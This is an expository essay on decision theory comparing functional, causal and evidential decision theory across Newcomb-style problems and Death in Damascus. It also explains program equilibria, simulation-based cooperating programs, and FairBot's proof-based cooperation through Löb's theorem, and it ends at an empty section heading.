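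The case assumes an agent who starts with an odd belief about herself. An EDT agent who expected to take the 100 dollars would take it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory of choice shouldn't make the choice depend on what the agent expects to do.

When an FDT agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself, one node in the graph has arrows to both players' acts. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and gives her 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gives her 1, so she cooperates. A CDT agent changes only her own act in the graph, so she defects. An EDT agent cooperates because her choice is evidence of the copy's.

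Altair extends the calculation to an opponent who may be using a different algorithm. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's algorithm with probability *t*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *c* regardless of what she would do. Using the same payoffs:

Cooperating: 2*t* + 2(1 − *t*)*c*

Defecting: 1 + 2(1 − *t*)*c*

She should cooperate if *t* is above 0.5. If the opponent cooperates whatever she does, *t* is zero and she defects. When *t* and *c* are both 0.5, the players match 75% of the time, which is an EDT agent's threshold for cooperating. The two theories recommend different actions if the players match for some other reason. If both come from a town where 95% of people cooperate out of habit, they will usually match, but an FDT agent who isn't following the habit has no reason to think her output affects her opponent's.

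The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay 1,000 dollars to vote, and who each receive 1,000,000 dollars if all ten do. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, none votes unless she is convinced that the other nine will. If they all know that everyone follows FDT, each treats the ten choices as a single output. Voting then gains her 999,000 dollars and not voting gains her nothing, so all ten vote. This result depends on the agents knowing which theory the others use, and voters in a real election don't know that.

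### How the formula treats an observation

The CDT formula conditions on the observation *x*, so the agent discards every outcome that *x* rules out. In the FDT formula, *x* is only an input to the algorithm, so a new observation changes which node the agent sets but not the probabilities she uses to evaluate the result.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how this works. To make the problem well defined, suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box *on seeing it full*. If she instead predicted what the agent will actually do, an agent who planned to take one box if the second was empty and both if it was full would make every prediction false. An FDT agent's graph now has two nodes, FDT(full) and FDT(empty), and the prediction determines which of them controls the agent's act.

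Suppose an FDT agent sees the million, and would take both boxes if she saw the second one empty. If she sets FDT(full) to "one box", the predictor fills the box with probability 0.99 and she gets 1,000,000 dollars. Otherwise she finds it empty and takes the 1,000, for an average of 990,010. If she sets FDT(full) to "both boxes", she gets 1,001,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and 1,000 with probability 0.99, for an average of 11,000. She therefore takes only the million and leaves the thousand behind. CDT and EDT agents condition on the full box and take both.

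An FDT agent also has no reason to avoid looking. She averages 990,000 dollars if the box is opaque and 990,010 if it is transparent, because she can take the thousand when she sees that the box is empty. She would therefore pay up to 10 dollars to see inside, while an EDT agent would pay up to 979,000 dollars to avoid seeing inside.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. Once the agent is in the city, she sets the node for what her algorithm returns when it observes that she is safe. In the graph, this node has arrows to whether she pays and to whether the driver believed her. If the driver is right 99% of the time, she loses 10,990 dollars on average by outputting "pay" and 990,000 by outputting "keep the money", so she pays. To evaluate keeping the money, she imagines that she was probably left in the desert, although she can see that she is in the city. A CDT or EDT agent takes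 it as given that she is safe, and keeps the money.

An updateless agent assigns these same values to the corresponding policies, and FDT also agrees with updateless theories about blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will refuse even when the blackmailer sent her the letter by mistake, as long as such mistakes are rare enough that refusing is better on average. The same reasoning leads her to take the bomb in the case where it is in a transparent box.

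Yudkowsky and Soares's formula selects an act for one observation at a time, as Dai's first version of updateless decision theory did. They prefer a version in which the agent selects a whole policy, though they say the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. In one such problem, from Dai, two numbered copies of an agent win only if they pick different letters. The copies have different inputs, so they set different nodes, and an agent who chooses one output at a time may fail to coordinate with her copy.

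### Refusing to pay for good news

FDT and EDT recommend different actions in XOR Blackmail. A predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if she either has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. In an FDT agent's graph, the node for what she would do on receiving the letter has an arrow to the predictor's decision to send it, but none to the termites.

Neither output changes the chance of termites, and "pay" only brings her more letters. With the figures used earlier, she loses 10,990 dollars on average if she sets the output to "pay" and 10,000 if she sets it to "refuse", so she refuses. (Levinstein and Soares charge a payer the extra 1,000 even when she has termites, although the predictor wouldn't have written to her in that case. Leaving it out doesn't change the verdict.)

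A CDT agent also refuses, but she thinks that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would have been no different. If the house does have termites, this means that a predictor she believes to be infallible would have made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she wouldn't have received the letter. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that her house is sound.

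### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares think intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to decide between theories, so they look for cases with a less disputed answer. They begin with a version of Death in Damascus, a problem Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay 1 dollar to flee to Aleppo. She dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Otherwise she survives, which she values at 1,000 dollars. Death is a perfect predictor, and he chose his city yesterday.

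For an FDT agent, the output of her algorithm determines both where she goes and where Death goes. Staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, so she stays, as an EDT agent would.

A CDT agent's deliberation does not reach a stable decision. Suppose she starts 90% confident that she will stay. She is then 90% confident that Death is in Damascus, and because she treats his location as independent of her choice, she values staying at 100 dollars and fleeing at 899. She therefore leans towards fleeing to Aleppo. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she also becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

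The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, has her continue deliberating until she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. At that point the two options are equally good, and she may choose either. She dies either way, and almost half the time she also pays a dollar to travel.

Levinstein and Soares add a case of Ahmed's in which the CDT agent's mistake costs her more than a dollar. Travel is now free, and a stranger offers to sell her a coin for 1 dollar. The coin is truly random, so if she uses it to choose her city, Death can do no better than guess. Buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival, worth 499 dollars after the price, and without it she is certain to die. But under CDT, at least one of the two cities always seems to be worth 500 dollars or more, because the probabilities of finding Death in each add up to 1. She therefore turns down the coin and dies, while FDT and EDT agents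 buy it.

Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They designed Death on Olympus to rule out that escape. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay 1,001 dollars to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is again worth 1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501. Her payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
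|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city is better for the agent than Olympus, wherever Death is. Climbing Olympus is therefore causally dominated, meaning that another act would leave her better off in every state that her act can't influence. Every standard version of CDT forbids it, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets 0. An FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which Death is where she is. In those she gets 500 on Olympus and 0 in either city, so she climbs, as an EDT agent would.

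A causal theorist can adapt Sobel's reply about Newcomb's problem and say that the climber who meets Death on the summit could have had 1,000 dollars' worth of life by staying in Damascus, because Death was already on his way to the mountain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that comparing acts this way is like asking what would happen if a calculator working out 6288 + 1048 displayed 3159 while the sum stayed at 7336. They add that dominance can't serve as a neutral test, because an FDT agent has her own version of it. She holds fixed that Death will be wherever she is, and by that standard the cities are the bad choices.

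The case shows that accepting causal dominance commits an agent to turning down 500 dollars in favour of an act she knows will bring her nothing, though this doesn't refute someone who already accepts the principle.

### Where the arrows go

It is easy to see what depends on the agent's algorithm in these cases, but not in Murder Lesion, a case of Joyce's that Levinstein and Soares also discuss. The agent wants to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit.

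There should be no arrow from the lesion to FDT(*x*), because a function returns the same output on the same inputs even if the person computing it has a lesion. The lesion must therefore affect her act in some other way, which the story doesn't specify. Levinstein and Soares suggest that some people are wired to shoot, or not to shoot, whatever they conclude, and that the lesion affects which wiring they have. Everyone else does what FDT recommends. In the cases where the agent's reasoning makes a difference, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she shoots.

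By the original story's percentages, two thirds of shooters have the lesion. Shooters average about −16.7, while people who don't shoot get 0. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse on average, because the difference comes from factors that no recommendation could change. They also acknowledge that filling in the story differently could change the answer. FDT's recommendation in such cases depends on how the modeller connects the algorithm to the act.

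The graph is different in a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, where an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares argue that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would decide in such situations, so they draw an arrow from the agent's algorithm to whether she is a psychopath. With that arrow in the graph, she does not press the button.

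### Six theories on two axes

FDT differs from CDT both in how the agent treats her observations and in what she takes to depend on her choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate these two differences in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They give every variable in a causal graph a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An accurate prediction depends on this policy, which also determines the act.

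Their classification has two axes. The first is how the agent supposes that she has chosen an option. An evidential agent conditions on it, a causal agent intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes, and a functional agent intervenes on it in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The second is how she treats observations. An updateful agent ranks acts and conditions on what she has seen, whereas an updateless agent ranks policies without conditioning on what she has seen. The updateless agent has to make both changes, because if she ranked policies but still conditioned on seeing the million, a policy of taking both boxes would still come out ahead.

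The combinations give six theories. The table shows what each recommends in Newcomb's problem, in the version with transparent boxes when the agent sees the million, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
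| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When the agent can see the million, all three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes, and all three updateless theories recommend taking only one. In the twin case, the agent has nothing to observe before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference, and only the two causal theories recommend defecting.

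Updateless CDT therefore solves only part of the problem. It recommends taking one box because the predictor examines the agent's own policy, which is a physical cause of the prediction. But it still recommends defecting against a twin, because the twin's policy is a separate physical object. MacDermott and colleagues imagine that the same source code compiles into a policy for each player. If the agent intervenes on her own compiled policy, the twin's doesn't change, so defecting raises her payoff by 1 whatever the twin does. An FDT agent intervenes on how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both policies.

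The same flaw can arise with predictions. If the predictor had studied the twin instead of the agent, the agent's policy would have no causal effect on the prediction, and an updateless CDT agent would take both boxes. A blackmailer could likewise get around her policy of refusing threats by testing his threat on a copy of her.

Barnett's causal theory does recommend cooperating with this twin, because both players' behaviour comes from the same source code. It doesn't recommend cooperating with a program whose author arrived at the same algorithm independently. An FDT agent cooperates with both and doesn't need to know where the other program came from.

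Updateless EDT and FDT have identical rows in the table, and MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They know of no problems where the two theories disagree except ones that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. In principle, an updateless EDT agent could learn what she needs by watching how agents with different policies fare, and an updateless CDT agent could learn it from an experiment that assigned policies at random. But MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe an observation or experiment from which an FDT agent could learn what depends on her algorithm.

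## Program games: cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Game theorists change the game and leave the theory of choice alone, rather than working out what depends on an agent's algorithm. Each player submits a computer program to play on her behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. If one program's move then depends on the other program, this is because a computer has read or run a file, which is ordinary causation.

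### The game and its equilibria

Any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, can serve as the basis of a program game. Player 1 submits a program *p*₁ and player 2 submits a program *p*₂. A computer runs each program with the other's text as input, and the players get whatever the two moves would have earned them in the original game. If *p*₁(*p*₂) is the move *p*₁ makes after receiving *p*₂, player 1's payoff is:

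u₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁))

The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's program stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

The rules have to cover programs that never stop running. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the concept its name, uses a simple programming language without loops, so every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows a rule that counts failure to halt as defecting. A program may also need its own source code to compare with the opponent's. Either the computer supplies it, or the programmer writes a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

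The main example predates Tennenholtz's work. Oesterheld traces it to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein published it again in 1998. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He imagines two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would prefer to use the other's space and keep her own private, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

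Some real organisations could play such games. In a podcast interview, *49* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. Firms that trade shares by computer have less reason to publish theirs, because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. He also compares a government's public rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code.

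### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all describe for the Prisoner's Dilemma has one instruction:

If the opponent's program is identical to this program, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this copy-matching program, the texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 if her program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it chooses at random. All of these are less than 2, so she has no reason to change her program. The same argument applies to player 1, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

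In the original game, defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. In the program game, no program is best against every opponent. A program that always defects gets 3 against one that always cooperates, but it gets only 1 against the copy-matching program, while a copy of that program would get 2.

The copy-matching program behaves a little like Hofstadter's superrational player, who cooperates with others who reason as she does. But its programmer has done the reasoning in advance, and the program only compares two strings of characters, without reasoning about correlation or calculating an expected utility.

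### Which payoffs the players can reach

The same method can enforce many other outcomes. Tennenholtz's program contains a list of strategies for the players to follow and a punishment for each player. If all the submitted texts match, each program plays its own part. If one player's text differs, the others punish her by playing the strategies that most limit her payoff. The most she can still get against those strategies is her threat point.

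A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it with some combination of strategies, where each player may randomise independently. It is individually rational if every player gets at least her threat point. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce exactly the sets of payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational. This is called a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. Players in a repeated game punish a defection in later rounds, but programs can punish it in a single round because they read each other's code before they move.

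In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 1 cooperates with probability *x* and player 2 with probability *y*. Averaging over the four cells of the table used earlier gives:

Player 1: 1 + 2*y* − *x*

Player 2: 1 + 2*x* − *y*

A player whose opponent always defects can get 1 by defecting, so each player's threat point is 1. Player 1 gets at least 1 if *x* is no more than 2*y*, and player 2 does if *y* is no more than 2*x*. The theorem therefore allows any outcome in which neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

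That includes some unequal outcomes. Oesterheld gives an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With these payoffs, the first player gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the texts would no longer match, the other program would defect, and she would get at most 1. But no equilibrium has one player always cooperating and the other always defecting, because the cooperator would get 0 and could do better by submitting a program that defects. The theorem doesn't determine which of the permitted outcomes the players will reach.

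### One extra space

The copy-matching program cooperates only if the opponent's text is identical to its own, so one extra space in player 2's file makes both programs defect. Rewording the instruction as "if the opponent's program is different from this program, defect; otherwise, cooperate" has the same effect. Each player then gets 1, even though both wanted to cooperate and wrote programs to do so.

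Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact program they will both submit. Agreement is harder for people who write their programs at different times, or whose programs also have many other things to do. Oesterheld (2018) calls the copy-matching equilibrium fragile in *Robust program equilibrium* and thinks people are unlikely to reach it in practice.

Looser tests of the text can be fooled. Filan took part in a tournament for short programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated with any program containing a line that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, from about 2014, in which many programs searched for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected.

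A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is worded. This is hard to define. The copy-matching program and its reworded version seem to do the same thing, but Filan points out that they behave differently, since each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other. According to Oesterheld, the field has no formal definition of robustness. There are good arguments that some programs are more robust than others, but no equilibrium concept yet captures what the more robust ones have in common.

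### Running the opponent's program

A program can find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. A simple mirror program does this, giving the opponent's program the mirror's own text as input and copying the result. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Extra spaces in the opponent's code don't affect the mirror's choice.

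The mirror works well if one player submits first and the other sees her program before submitting his own. The second player gets 2 if his program cooperates with the mirror and 1 if it defects, so he submits one that cooperates. But if both players submit mirrors, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever produces a move.

Oesterheld solves this with a small probability ε (epsilon) of not looking:

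With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's text and copy its move.

When two such programs meet, each program, simulated or not, cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs the other. The chance that the chain continues past *n* simulations is therefore less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The chain averages 9 simulations when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies the move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate every time and each gets 2.

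To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose player 2 replaces her program with one that defects with probability *d* when it faces player 1's. Player 1's program runs hers with the same input that it receives in the real game, so the simulated program also defects with probability *d*. Player 1's program copies this unless it has already cooperated, and so defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. In the payoff formula for player 2, *y* is 1 − *d* and *x* is 1 − (1 − ε)*d*, which gives:

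1 + 2[1 − (1 − ε)*d*] − (1 − *d*) = 2 − (1 − 2ε)*d*

If ε is below one half, any amount of defecting leaves her with less than 2. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, which is 1.2 when ε is 0.1. At one half she neither gains nor loses by defecting, and above one half she gains. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with those payoffs the program is an equilibrium up to ε = 2/3.

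Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit for tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in the first round. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, since it gets 1 − ε against a program that always defects, where defecting would have got it 1. He shows that other strategies that look only at the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and that each program is as exploitable as the original strategy.

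A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the program take longer to run. Filan finds the long exchanges wasteful because the programs repeat the same step many times without gaining new information. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the repetition and skip it. His 2022 note also shows that, unlike the copy-matching program, this program cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

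### Cooperating with a rock

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Filan considers this a defect because most things in the world aren't strategic agents, and a program shouldn't give up payoff to cooperate with something like a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

Oesterheld agrees about the rock but is less sure about a program that someone has submitted on purpose. The owner may have chosen it at random from a list. Program 0 always cooperates, and each later program runs the opponent against the program before it and copies the opponent's move. An opponent that defects against program 0 gains 1 if the owner has submitted program 0, but loses 2 if the owner has submitted program 1, which copies the defection.

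Suppose the owner submits program *k* with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, so each program is slightly less likely than the one before. Defecting against program *k* changes the opponent's average payoff by ε(1 − ε)ᵏ × [1 − 2(1 − ε)], which is negative when ε is below one half. This limit on ε is the same as before because the owner makes the random choice that Oesterheld's program would have made while running. An opponent who reads a program that always cooperates should therefore consider who submitted it and what else they might have submitted.

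### More players and more outcomes

With three players, Oesterheld's program can run forever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so when ε is small, simulations multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the process then halts with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, it runs forever with a probability of at least 8/9.

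Running only one randomly chosen opponent's program avoids this, and is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where everyone can punish by defecting. It isn't enough when the punishment has to fall on a particular player. In one of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, because player 2's program may have defected unprovoked or may have simulated player 3's, seen it defect, and defected in response.

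Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting a program control the random numbers that its simulations receive. Suppose all the programs read the same random sequence, with entries between 0 and 1. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. If the count is three, it acts as if it were in the fourth round of a repeated game, and reconstructs the first three rounds by running all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence. A simulated program has fewer rounds to reconstruct than the program running it, so the process ends. The original program then has the whole history and can identify who defected first.

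The number of simulations still grows very quickly, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so the average running time becomes finite if the programs store each result and reuse it.

With shared random numbers, these programs can reach every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than her threat point. This includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. Simulation therefore achieves nearly everything that comparing program texts does, without requiring the texts to match.

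Cooper and colleagues obtain a comparable result for programs that each have only their own random numbers, in games where every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. The formula 1 + 2*y* − *x* shows that the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs meets this condition. For games in general, they prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

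In their counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Each pirate's threat point is therefore at most 9, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate.

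Enforcing it requires two pirates to notice a defection at the same time. Suppose pirate 1's program uses her private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. In the simplest version of the construction, each of the others independently detects this at most three quarters of the time, so both detect it at most 9 times in 16. She averages at least 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers and at least 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are better than 10, so she defects. Cooper and colleagues show that no other program can fix this if it learns about its opponents only by running them and doesn't punish a defector by running forever. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

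They also describe a two-player trust game where running the opponent's program twice matters. Player 1 has 3 dollars, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends them, they double to 6, and player 2 can keep everything or return 4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4 dollars. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns 4 dollars both times.

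Suppose player 2 instead tries a program that keeps everything with probability *g*. If player 1 ran it once, player 2 would average (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) dollars. When *g* is 0.25, that is 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 dollars he would get by being honest. When player 1 runs it twice, player 2 averages (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) dollars, or about 1.69 at the same *g*, and no amount of cheating gets him more than 2 dollars.

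### Why a causal reasoner can submit these programs

The trust game resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, since player 1 decides whether to help by predicting what player 2 will do. But even under CDT, player 2 has a reason to be honest, because player 1's program will run player 2's program and send the money only if that program pays player 1 back.

Someone who submits a program can therefore follow CDT throughout. She treats her opponent's program as fixed, because her submission doesn't affect which program he submits, but she lets his move depend on her submission, because his program will read or run hers before it moves. Tennenholtz defines equilibrium using the same comparison, in which one player's program changes and the others stay fixed. The person submitting the program needs neither evidential reasoning nor an account of what would follow if her algorithm returned a different output.

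The table shows the average payoff from each program she might submit (rows) against each program the opponent might have submitted (columns), with ε = 0.1.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate | Copy-matching | Oesterheld's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy-matching | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Oesterheld's | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Under CDT, she gives each column a probability, uses the same probabilities for every row, and picks the row with the highest average payoff. Against these opponents, the copy-matching program never does worse than always defecting, and does better if there is any chance of meeting its copy. Suppose she thinks the opponent has submitted Oesterheld's program with probability *g* and a program that always defects otherwise. Submitting Oesterheld's program is worth 0.9 + 1.1*g*, and always defecting 1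 + 0.2*g*, so she should submit Oesterheld's program if *g* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

Two identical CDT agents would both defect if they chose their moves directly. In the program game, they can both submit a copy-matching program and cooperate, even though each regards the other's submission as causally independent of its own. Each needs to expect the other to submit the copy-matching program, because it is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect.

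Submitting a program is a form of precommitment. Schelling's house buyer gains by committing to a single price before the seller can. A program can instead commit to a response, such as cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and both players can make such commitments at the same time. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way to define these conditional commitments exactly.

### When nobody is left to submit

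An agent that is itself a program can't choose which program to submit, as an owner can. Suppose it uses CDT to choose its move each time it runs. It reads the opponent's code and compares its two moves. The opponent already has its code, and nothing it does now will change that code. It therefore treats the opponent's move as fixed, finds that defecting scores 1 more, and defects. Against Oesterheld's program with ε at 0.1, it gets 1.2, while a program that cooperated would get 2, so an owner who followed CDT wouldn't submit a program that followed CDT.

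The program could try to take over its owner's role by writing and submitting a replacement, but like any CDT agent that rewrites itself, it can't influence an opponent that has already acted on its old code.

CDT may recommend cooperating with an opponent who simulates the agent, by the argument Neal makes about Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld's program runs the agent's code on exactly the input it would receive in the real game, so an agent that can wonder about its situation can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real game. Let *h* be the probability that it is in the simulation, and suppose it wants the real player to do well. Cooperating gains 2 if the agent is simulated, because Oesterheld's program will copy the move, and loses 1 if it is real. CDT then favours cooperating when *h* is above one third. With ε at 0.1, there are on average 0.9 simulated runs for every real one.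 If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of these runs, *h* is about 47%, and it cooperates.

This doesn't work against an opponent who only reads the code. It also doesn't help people, because they can't choose their own program in advance as an owner can. The hitchhiker couldn't do so before meeting the driver, nor could the blackmail victim before the letter came. The theory of program games covers which program an owner should submit, but not whether the hitchhiker should pay after reaching the city.

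## Cooperation by proof: programs that reason about each other's code

The copy-matching program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and Oesterheld's program has to run its opponent. A program can also find out what its opponent will do by proving it from the opponent's code. For example, if a program's only instruction is "cooperate", a reader can conclude without running it that it cooperates with everybody. A program that can draw such conclusions can recognise a cooperative opponent however the opponent's code is written.

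Proving something about an opponent is difficult because the opponent may be trying to prove something about the program at the same time. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that two such programs can still cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had found the central proof earlier but left it unpublished. The proposed alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired the paper, although its programs follow fixed rules and don't calculate expected utilities.

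### FairBot

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA covers only numbers, but any text can be encoded as a number, so "program X cooperates with program Y" can become a statement of arithmetic. FairBot has one rule:

If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

The rule refers to FairBot's own code, which the programmer can arrange with a quine.

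Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is narrower than the sense used so far, since it covers only the worst payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot is unexploitable in this sense as long as everything PA proves is true, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, for a payoff of 1, and cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, for a payoff of 2.

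When FairBot meets another FairBot, each proves that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. FairBot's rule also seems to allow an outcome where neither finds a proof and both defect, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P mean "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then PA can prove P outright.

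Löb's theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes "□P → P" for every P, since it means only that P is true if PA proves it. Yet PA can prove "□P → P" only when it can also prove P. If P is "0 = 1", then "□P → P" amounts to "PA does not prove that 0 = 1", because PA can prove that 0 is not 1. This means that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove it, PA could also prove that 0 = 1. PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

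In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) interpret Löb's theorem as a result about self-fulfilling prophecies. They mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that depends on the patient's believing in it. If the patient reasons as PA does and knows that believing in the cure would make it work, the patient can conclude that it will work. FairBot's cooperation is self-fulfilling in the same way, because a proof that two FairBots cooperate causes them to cooperate.

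### The proof for two FairBots

Suppose two people have written FairBots separately. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This follows from the code. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 does, and the other way round.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
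3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of both statements can extract a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. FairBot 1 searches for a proof of B, finds one and cooperates. FairBot 2 does the same with A.

Only line 1 depends on what the programs contain, and it holds for any program that follows FairBot's rule, so an extra space or a different programming language makes no difference. Barasz and colleagues show that even the axioms can differ, as long as both sets can prove everything that some common system proves, and that system can carry out the argument. In their most extreme example, one FairBot has an axiom that PA is consistent and the other has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they still cooperate.

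However, the second of these FairBots is no longer safe. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can use that false assumption to prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0.

Two ordinary FairBots form a program equilibrium. If one player replaces hers with a program that defects against FairBot, the other player's FairBot defects too, and she gets 1 instead of 2. In a workshop version of the same paper, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress that the players can reach this equilibrium without first agreeing on a program text, as they must with the copy-matching program.

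### Why the circle does not block the proof

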